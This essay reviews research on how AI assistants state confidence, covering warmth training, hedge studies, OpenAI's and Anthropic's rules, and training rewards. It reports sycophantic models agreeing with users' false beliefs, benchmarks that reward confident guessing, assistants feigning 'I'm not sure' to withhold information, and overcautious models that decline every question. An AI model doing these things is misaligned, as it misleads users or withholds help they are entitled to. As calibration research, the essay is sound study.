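These results seem to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt about their own behaviour, but that study fixed the verdict in each reply and changed only the tone. In the Oxford experiment, the models could change the verdict, and they did. A model trained on thousands of replies edited for warmth may learn to change more than tone, even if each edit left the facts alone.

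It is less clear that warmth in itself was responsible. The instructions for rewriting asked for validation of the user's feelings, and a model could easily extend that from "it makes sense that you're upset" to "it makes sense that you think so". A version trained to be friendly without validating anything would help to separate the two. (Plenty of good nurses manage it.)

The method was also simpler than commercial training, because the models learned from warm examples with no reward for accuracy. A company that combines several rewards might avoid losing accuracy. However, Meta's chatbot became less helpful when Meta trained it to earn hearts, even with a separate reward for helpfulness. This supports the Oxford result only indirectly, if at all, because helpfulness isn't the same as accuracy.

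Like OpenAI's figures, the experiment concerns accuracy rather than calibration. Its main results don't show whether the warm models sounded surer or more tentative when they were wrong.

### Why errors might rise in both directions

Adding warmth raised errors in the experiment. Errors also rose in the Luna update, in which OpenAI tried to remove flattery. OpenAI has not said what caused the increase in Luna, so the explanations below are conjectures.

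Shorter answers may account for all of Luna's loss of accuracy. The cold models suggest that a developer can remove warmth with little or no loss of accuracy, and perhaps with some gain. If cutting compliments prevented a few of Luna's errors while cutting length caused a larger number, its total errors would rise, and its results would still be consistent with those of the cold models. The larger fall on HealthBench Hard fits this explanation, because the answer to a difficult medical question often depends on conditions that take space to explain. The improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol shows only that a developer can avoid the loss, or offset it with a better model.

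Training a model to be warm or brief may also discourage it from correcting users. If a user with a cold asks which antibiotic works fastest, a good answer has to explain that antibiotics don't work on colds. A warm model may avoid saying so because it contradicts the user, and a brief model may skip the explanation to save a sentence or two and just name a drug. The warm models lost more accuracy on questions that included a false belief, which fits this explanation. But it can't be the full explanation, because they also made more mistakes on neutral questions, where there was nothing to correct.

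The order of the words in a reply might matter too. Each token a model writes depends on those before it, so working through a problem in the reply can help it reach the right answer. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August models at the lowest reasoning settings, to match the vast majority of use. If it tested Luna the same way, the model had little chance to reason before replying, and a shorter reply would have left it less room to find a mistake. A warm reply could cause a different problem by opening with sympathy or agreement, which the model then has to continue consistently. GPT-5.5 Instant called a piece of algebra correct and found the error several lines later, but a model that stops sooner or agrees more readily may never find it.

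A developer could test this by letting a model work out its answer privately before writing it up in the required style. If the extra errors disappear, the style was interfering with the reasoning, but if they remain, the training probably changed what the model will tell the user.

Both models may simply have declined to answer less often, and this possibility matters most for stated confidence. "I'm not sure" can sound cold to someone who wants help and look like padding to someone who wants a short reply. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, knows the answers to 80 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 20 correctly. If it admits ignorance on 10 of the 20 and guesses the rest, it will give 7.5 wrong answers on average. If training reduces those admissions to four, it will give 12. That is a 60% increase with no change in what the model knows, because it now guesses on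 six questions where it used to admit doubt.

An error rate alone can't distinguish this from a loss of knowledge, but OpenAI could also count how often each version of Luna declined to answer and how often it hedged claims that the grader found false. To separate the effects of the two style changes, it could train four models from the 7 October version for the same length of time: one with no new style, one only more concise, one only less flattering, and one with both changes. If errors rose even in the model with no new style, further training itself contributed to the errors. Results from the cold models largely rule this out for the Oxford experiment, but it remains possible for Luna.

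## What readers infer from hedged and unhedged answers

When a developer trains an assistant to use fewer caveats, readers lose information only if the caveats used to appear at different rates on right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and adds a caveat to 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. Answers with the caveat are wrong 20% of the time, and so are answers without it, so removing the caveat wouldn't make errors harder to spot.

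Now suppose the caveat appears on 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the caveat | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| Without the caveat | 72 | 8 | 10% |

A reader who checks only the 20 answers with the caveat will find 12 of the 20 mistakes, while a reader who checks 20 answers chosen at random will find about four.

The ratio of the two rates measures how much a reader learns from the caveat. Here it is 60% to 10%, or six. Before the reader sees whether there is a caveat, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 4. Seeing one multiplies those odds by six, to 6 to 4, which is a 60% chance that the answer is wrong. In the first case the ratio is one, so the caveat doesn't change the odds.

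A developer can also make hedges much less informative by adding caveats. If the assistant starts to hedge half of its right answers and still hedges 60% of its wrong ones, hedged answers are wrong 23% of the time and unhedged ones 17%. Readers can then learn little from a hedge about whether an answer is wrong.

### Medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that language models included disclaimers in 26.3% of their answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. The paper recommends requiring a disclaimer in every medical reply and adapting it to the severity of the case. If every reply had a disclaimer, readers could not use its presence to tell which replies were wrong. Any information would have to come from how the disclaimer was adapted.

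*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, found that 85% of 35,055 replies recommended seeing a professional and 11% included a disclaimer about the model's lack of qualifications. Both rates varied with the model and with who seemed to be asking. Models recommended a professional in 95% of replies when a patient or caregiver described the case, but in 66% when a clinician described the same case. Qwen 3.5 Plus included the disclaimer in 91% of its replies, while 21 models included it in fewer than 2%.

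A patient can't use advice that appears in 95% of replies to tell good replies from bad ones. The advice may still be sound. "See a doctor" gives the patient a next step, unlike "I'm not a doctor."

### What people believe without a hedge

In practice, readers have to guess from the wording how often each kind of answer is wrong, which the worked example assumes they know. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested how well 301 participants in the United States could judge this. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw.

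The models' internal confidence was much better calibrated than the readers' estimates. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the answers' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
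|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models therefore had usable information about their own errors, but very little of it reached the reader. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject had about the same calibration error on GPT-3.5's answers as everyone else (0.289 versus 0.292).

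All three models are old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so participants saw more errors than ordinary users would have. GPT-3.5 was right on only about half of its questions. This high error rate probably exaggerates how much people overestimate a chatbot in everyday use, but it doesn't account for the gap in the table, because the model's confidence and the readers' confidence were measured on the same answers.

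In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while bare answers of about nine words gave no reasons. Readers trusted the long explanations most and the bare answers least, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. This is an argument for the shorter replies OpenAI has been promising, since cutting an explanation may remove some unearned trust even if the model's hedges stay the same.

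In the same experiment, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. To find out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the judgements where it did. For example, when the model had little confidence in an answer, they kept the judgements of people who had read "I am not sure".

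In the matched set, the calibration gap narrowed substantially for all three models, though readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models. Readers also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently well placed. Someone who did might learn to rely on the hedges more, so the simulation may understate the benefit.

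Although matched wording improved participants' judgement, it didn't make their own answers in the multiple-choice experiments more accurate. People could tell that the model was probably wrong but didn't know what was right, so a hedge is of limited use to readers who can't check the answer. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

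### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them check any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real replies that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four.

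One of these groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| Result | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
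|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same directions, but neither was significant. When the researchers compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was in how much people wanted to use the system, so the study doesn't show that first-person hedges do more to reduce agreement or improve accuracy.

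The hedges improved accuracy even though they were uninformative. The AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people rely on it less was likely to help. The hedges also prompted people to check its answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The group without the AI used a search for 93% of answers and had the best results.

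First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may also have made people wary of answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in the other two groups that used the AI. Consistent with this, about 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7% of the group that saw impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear". The impersonal group was more likely to blame a hard question or conflicting sources. The analysis of wrong answers was exploratory, so the result needs to be tested in a new study.

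### Hedges placed on the mistakes

A more recent experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), compared well-placed hedges with poorly placed ones. It used a puzzle in which a person who can't see the AI's board tells the AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The 210 participants, all in the United Kingdom, read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and decided whether to accept each move. About 36% of the moves were right.

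| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with hedges where the model had reported more doubt | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and the board itself | 30% | 65% |

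With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Describing the piece exactly cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, even though the description expressed no doubt. A specific claim gives readers something to compare with what they asked for. Hedging the wrong moves cut their acceptance by a further 21 points, while acceptance of the right ones fell only slightly.

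To place those hedges, the researchers had to know which moves were wrong. A real assistant has to rely on its own estimate, and the version that did so gave no significant improvement over the description alone. Of the moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges gave participants almost no information about which moves were wrong. Participants thought the AI sounded about equally unsure in both versions. They had noticed the hedges but couldn't know which ones to take seriously.

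The poorly placed hedges also seemed to do some harm. On right moves that the model had hedged, acceptance was 49%, compared with 87% among people who saw the same moves without the hedge. On wrong moves that it hadn't hedged, acceptance was slightly higher than before, 62% instead of 56%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. These comparisons cover few moves and are only descriptive. (The paper also describes Kim and colleagues as having found no gain in accuracy from hedges. They found a gain of nearly nine points.)

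Poelitz and colleagues studied an unusual task with a model that was wrong most of the time, and participants' decisions had no effect on the game. Their results still fit the worked example well. People responded to both kinds of hedge, but only hedges that tracked errors helped them.

### The same doubt in other words and other languages

Hedges differ in strength. In the experiment where people saw only the opening words of an answer, Zhou and colleagues also recorded how often participants, all in the United States, relied on each phrase.

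| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little, but the range is still strikingly wide. "I'm not sure" was the most common hedge chat models produced in the same study, and when "maybe" followed it, people treated the answer almost like a refusal. Most people relied on answers with "most likely", although it also expresses some doubt. A developer who wants people to check doubtful answers without dismissing probable ones has to choose hedges carefully.

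People may interpret the same kind of phrase differently in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person judged 30 openings in English and 30 in the other language, so differences between the two languages can't be due to different people judging each one.

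In Japanese, people relied more on every kind of opening that expressed a degree of certainty, including hedged ones. GPT-4o hedges a great deal in Japanese, as is normal in the language. When researchers asked it to express its certainty, 59% of its expressions were weak. Readers discount the extra hedges, so these offer less protection than an English speaker would expect. French and German hedges worked about as well as English ones.

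The researchers also estimated how often people would rely on a wrong answer that began with a booster. They multiplied the share of such answers that were wrong by the share that people relied on, which gave 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese for GPT-4o. The estimate doesn't account for how often readers of each language encounter boosters. It also combines error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography trivia, so it's a rough guide to the risk in ordinary use.

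### The case for fewer caveats

Supporters of fewer caveats can argue that people stop noticing a warning they see every day, an effect psychologists call habituation. In the first worked example, where the caveat appears on nearly everything, ignoring it is also sensible. But people may then ignore the same words when they do matter.

This is plausible, but the direct evidence for AI disclaimers is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short passages on finance, medicine and AI, with the disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top or missing. Its placement made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Todkar sees signs of habituation in this, but the survey didn't vary how often people had seen a warning before. The measure is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12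 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw the bold one.

One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. If many people react this way, a routine disclaimer could make them less careful, but a single comment can't show how common the reaction is.

The Japanese results are consistent with habituation, because people discounted hedges most in the language where hedges are most routine. But the participants learned this from years of conversation with other people, and nobody knows whether a few months with a chatbot would have the same effect. A developer could test this by showing one group of users a warning on every reply and another group a warning only on doubtful replies. After a month, the developer could show both groups the same wrong answer with the same warning and count how many people in each group check it.

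Another weakness of general warnings appears in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information. A structured explanation of the risks reduced their trust in language models, especially when it was specific to health, but didn't make them more confident about deciding when to rely on them. Some may have made better decisions without feeling more confident, but a general warning doesn't help people choose between two answers, and it would be surprising if they felt that it did. Disclosing the risks was associated with more confidence in deciding when to rely on a model among people who knew more about AI, and with less among those who cared less for analytical thinking.

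There is better evidence that needless hedges make people distrust correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and a first-person hedge lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, and a first-person hedge raised it from 43.6% to 52.0%. These are exploratory estimates from one experiment, but they allow a rough calculation of when a hedge helps more than it hurts.

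An impersonal hedge raises readers' accuracy by 15.2 points when the answer is wrong and lowers it by 11.7 points when the answer is right, so it helps on balance only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. For a first-person hedge, which raises accuracy by 8.4 points on wrong answers and lowers it by 3.0 on right ones, the threshold is about 26%. Even random hedges helped in the experiment because half of the answers were wrong. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and hedges at random, the same figures imply that readers would be about 10 points less accurate on answers with an impersonal hedge and about 2 points less accurate on answers with a first-person hedge.

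The selective assistant at the start of this section passes both tests, because 60% of its hedged answers are wrong. The assistant that also hedges half of its right answers fails both, because only 23% of its hedged answers are wrong, and its readers would do better if it hedged less. The thresholds would depend on the subject, the stakes and how easily people can look things up, so a developer would need to measure them for its own users. It would also need to know how often its assistant's hedged answers are wrong.

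## Written rules and training methods for stating confidence

A developer who wants an assistant to hedge only when it is unsure can write a rule saying so or build this into the training rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such rules. The research on rewards is more exact, but much of it concerns small models and questions with a single right answer.

### OpenAI's rule on uncertainty

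OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the 27 October version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This matters more when the assistant is less sure or a wrong answer could do more harm. The assistant should therefore mention a slight doubt about a medicine's dose, but may not need to mention a larger doubt about a film's release year.

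Under OpenAI's guidelines, the assistant should by default express doubt in everyday language and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. OpenAI suggests "I don't know" when the assistant has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has one that could easily be wrong. It also suggests naming the source of the doubt, as in "If my sources are correct". Phrases of this last kind are probably the most useful, because they show the reader what to check. Using words instead of numbers makes replies more natural but calibration harder to test.

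In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the medicine is for. The approved reply asks for the name on the label. OpenAI marks both "It looks like ibuprofen," which is hedged, and "I can't answer that" as violations. OpenAI evidently doesn't accept even a hedged guess when a mistake could hurt someone and a simple question would settle the matter.

OpenAI is more lenient about a hard problem from a mathematics competition, counting two replies as having only minor issues. In one, the assistant admits that it couldn't find a solution. In the other, it gives a wrong answer but names the assumption it was unsure of.

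OpenAI's rule on uncertainty is only a guideline, so the context of a conversation can override it. The rule against misleading people is stronger, and only an explicit instruction can override it. A user who writes in a curt, hurried style might therefore get fewer hedges, but shouldn't get a misleading answer. The two rules overlap, because leaving out a needed "probably" can mislead, and the stronger rule also requires the assistant to be open about its confidence.

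The stronger rule also covers unjustified expressions of certainty. When a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a white lie. It approves a reply saying that nobody can predict her response.

Some of the approved replies express doubt that isn't real. In one, a developer has told a chatbot called Fred to conceal which model it runs on, and OpenAI accepts "I'm not sure" as Fred's answer. In another, a user probes for confirmation that certain chemicals can make a weapon, and OpenAI lets the assistant say, falsely, that it knows of no such use. OpenAI expects such probing to be extremely rare. But in both cases the assistant withholds information by claiming not to know it, so a reader can't always trust an assistant's "I'm not sure."

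### From a ranking to thresholds

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes of a question. The table follows OpenAI's order, but the values are invented because OpenAI gives none.

| Outcome, from best to worst | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.6 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 |

The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did not follow this order for wrong answers.

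An assistant doesn't know in advance which outcome it will get, but it may have an estimate of its chance of being right. If that chance is p, the average values of its three options are:

plain answer = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

hedged answer = 0.6p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.5

no answer = 0

Hedging is better than saying "I don't know" when 1.1p is greater than 0.5, or when p is above about 45%. A plain answer is better than a hedged one when 1.9p is greater than 1.5, or when p is above about 79%. The assistant should therefore answer plainly above 79%, hedge between 45% and 79%, and say that it doesn't know below 45%. At 60%, for example, a hedged answer is worth 0.16 on average and a plain answer is worth −0.2.

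If the developer removed hedging as an option, the assistant would do best to answer plainly when it was more than about 67% sure and stay silent otherwise. Readers would lose a useful lead on questions where it was 45% to 67% sure, and where it was 67% to 79% sure they would still get the answer but without the warning.

OpenAI's ranking doesn't determine where the thresholds should be. If a confident wrong answer scores −5 instead of −2, as it might in medicine, the assistant should hedge up to about 92% confidence. Users' dislike of hedges narrows the range where hedging is best. If a hedged right answer is worth only 0.3, that range is about 63% to 68%. If it is worth less than 0.25, hedging is never the best choice, so an assistant could follow OpenAI's order of the five outcomes exactly and never hedge.

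The calculation also assumes that the assistant's estimate of p is accurate. An assistant that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time will state them plainly. At 70%, a plain answer is worth 0.1 on average and a hedged one 0.27, so readers would be worse off even though the assistant applied the thresholds correctly.

### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec and released the less accurate update to GPT-6 Luna. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI wants its models to be transparent about what they know and don't know. Neither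 report mentions the ranking of outcomes, so it is safest to attribute it to the 2025 version.

OpenAI cut the style rules because it wanted replies to suit the user's preferences, language and culture, and it treated the user's feedback and context as evidence of those preferences. This is sensible for emojis and headings but riskier for hedges, because a user who writes "stop hedging" may be objecting to padding or to real doubt, and only the first is a matter of taste.

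OpenAI treats some rules as more than matters of taste. Users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model must not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. A similar rule for confidence would let users ask for a blunt verdict, but would not let the assistant drop a doubt just because the user seemed to want good news.

Commentators disagree about what counts as style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI also removed passages about loving humanity and being curious, and argues that calling them style guidance treats values as mere manner. Elsewhere in the new text that thezvi quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because it fails in situations its users didn't foresee. OpenAI found a similar fault in its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

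Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* also describes an example in the new version about admitting failure. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT must report that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay, rather than invent a death in the family.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how well they follow it. Such a test can check whether an assistant asks for the name on the blurry pill bottle, but it would not by itself measure calibration.

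### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Anthropic describes calibration as part of honesty. It wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and to express beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should base that confidence on evidence and reasoning, even when this puts it in tension with an official body.

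Anthropic also considers it unhelpful for Claude to add unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats. It regards deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone as a breach of honesty, which a rule about hedges alone would not cover.

OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer below a confident right answer, regardless of how sure the assistant was when it wrote it. Under Anthropic's principle, the hedge is a misstatement only if Claude wasn't in doubt. Anthropic's wording is therefore closer to faithfulness than to calibration, although its instruction to follow the evidence should make confident mistakes rarer.

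### A penalty that makes honesty pay

To train an assistant to state its confidence accurately, a developer needs a reward that it can't increase by exaggerating. The best-known solution is a squared-error penalty. If q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

−(q − y)²

Suppose an assistant has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows the penalty for four statements it might make.

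| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest statement has the lowest average penalty. This holds for every probability, because the average penalty when the true chance is p works out as

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

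The second term doesn't depend on what the assistant states. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the assistant does best by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and this one is the Brier score.

The penalty has to be squared. If it were just the distance between q and y, an assistant with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would do best to claim certainty. The adjusted reward that Leng and colleagues tested has a similar weakness.

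On its own, however, the squared penalty has an absurd solution. An assistant that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, and states 0% confidence in it, pays no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), therefore combine the penalty with the usual point for a right answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If the assistant states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, one with a 90% chance earns 0.81, and a deliberate mistake earns 0. The reward therefore encourages the assistant to look for the answer most likely to be right, as well as to report its confidence honestly.

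Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. Another common rule sets the penalty at the negative logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to the actual outcome. An assistant that has a 50% chance of being right, and says so, would then be penalized about 0.69 and score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score zero.

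Damani and colleagues had a model reason about a question, answer it and state a numerical confidence. They compared their reward with the standard one, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and with separate classifiers that estimate confidence afterwards. Their reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not in the training data. The standard reward made calibration worse.

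This method requires questions with known answers, and it produces confidence as a number. An assistant that followed OpenAI's preference for conversational language would still have to put a figure such as 70% into words.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Telling an assistant the penalty for a mistake is a possible alternative to retraining it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and others that newer versions have since replaced. The questions came from school mathematics, medical examinations and graduate-level science. The researchers told the models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and that they could decline to answer.

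The warnings made almost no difference. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100 points for each wrong answer, a model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while a model that never answered would score zero.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that training has taught the models to answer regardless of the stakes. But overconfidence could explain some of the result. A model that wrongly estimates a 99.9% chance of being correct on every question would be right, by that estimate, to keep answering even with a penalty of 100. A researcher could separate the two explanations by also asking for the model's confidence in each answer and checking whether it still answers when that confidence is below the threshold.

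The researchers' remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the reward in training. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ (lambda) is the price of a mistake. Answering is worthwhile when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, the assistant should answer if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to about 91% with λ at 10 and about 99% with λ at 100. If λ is 0, there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so guessing can never lower the score.

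Mohamadi and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which it had to work out which of five to seven characters were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With the penalty λ set to 1, errors fell below 2%. The model declined to answer about 60% of hard puzzles but only about 10% of easy ones, so it had learned something about which answers were likely to be wrong.

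With λ at 10, the model first learned that declining was safe and only later learned when to risk an answer. After about 80 training steps, it answered "I don't know" to 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, that had fallen to about 10%, while it still declined more than 95% of the hard ones. With λ at 20, the model never recovered and ended up declining every puzzle.

The researchers then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult competition mathematics. The first three columns of results below contain their figures, some of them calculated by subtraction, and the last two come from applying the scoring formula to those figures. Scores are per 100 questions.

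| λ in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 removes about five wrong answers per 100 questions and only one right answer. Raising it from 1 to 10 removes another 3.5 wrong answers but also nearly 25 right ones. That is worthwhile if a mistake really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but most people asking a chatbot for homework help would find the stricter model very frustrating.

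The same trade-off appeared when the researchers trained on one set of medical questions and tested on another. They also compared Reinforced Hesitation with a version of Damani and colleagues' method, in which the model states its confidence and answers only if that confidence exceeds the threshold. The two methods did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did, particularly when the penalty was high.

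This may be because each hesitating model specialises in one threshold. The squared-error penalty is equivalent to testing the stated confidence at every threshold from 0% to 100% and averaging, so it doesn't favour the threshold that matters in a given use. But a stated number lets a single model serve people with different stakes, since a nurse can ignore anything below 95% while a quiz player acts on 55%.

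Mohamadi and colleagues tried to get this flexibility from a single hesitating model by varying the penalty λ during training and stating its value in the prompt. The model declined more often when the penalty was higher, but its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. For now, a developer using this method would need a separate model for each level of risk.

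Several models can be combined in a cascade, though, where the strictest model gets each question first and a more lenient one gets it only if the first doesn't answer. On the mathematics problems, the cascade was right 90.0% of the time with an average of 1.58 attempts per question, compared with 91.1% for taking the most common of 16 answers from the ordinary model. A chat assistant could also use the cascade to choose its wording, although the researchers didn't test this, by stating the strictest model's answers plainly and hedging those that only the most lenient model gave.

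Asking a model again after it says "I don't know" can produce less reliable answers. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with λ at 1 answered 77.5% correctly on the first attempt and said "I don't know" to 19.5%, which leaves about 3% wrong. When the researchers repeated the question up to 64 times, until the model gave an answer, it got 92.5% right and about 7% wrong. The repeats therefore added about 15 right answers and 4 wrong ones per 100 puzzles, so the extra answers were right about 79% of the time, compared with 96% of first-attempt answers. A chatbot user who keeps pressing "try again" after an "I don't know" is likely to get one of these less reliable answers, and its wording won't show that it is less reliable.

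### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), trace hallucination partly to benchmarks. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

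Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a benchmark should deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, which is 3 points at a threshold of 75%. In the example, the model that answers "I don't know" when unsure would keep its 60 points, while the model that guesses would fall to 64 − 108 = −44.

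Mohamadi and colleagues' test of warnings suggests that current models may not respond to a stated penalty, which is a difficulty for this proposal. But the proposal doesn't depend on an immediate response, because developers judged by scores that include a penalty have a reason to train models to take account of it. The results with Reinforced Hesitation suggest that such training can work, at least for one fixed penalty at a time.

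Penalties can also reward models for not answering. On the mathematics problems, the ordinary model would score −25.4 with a penalty of 10, so a program that printed "I don't know" 100 times would score higher. Benchmark designers would need to report both a model's score and how many questions it answered. They would also have to choose a penalty, and no single penalty suits both trivia and medicine.

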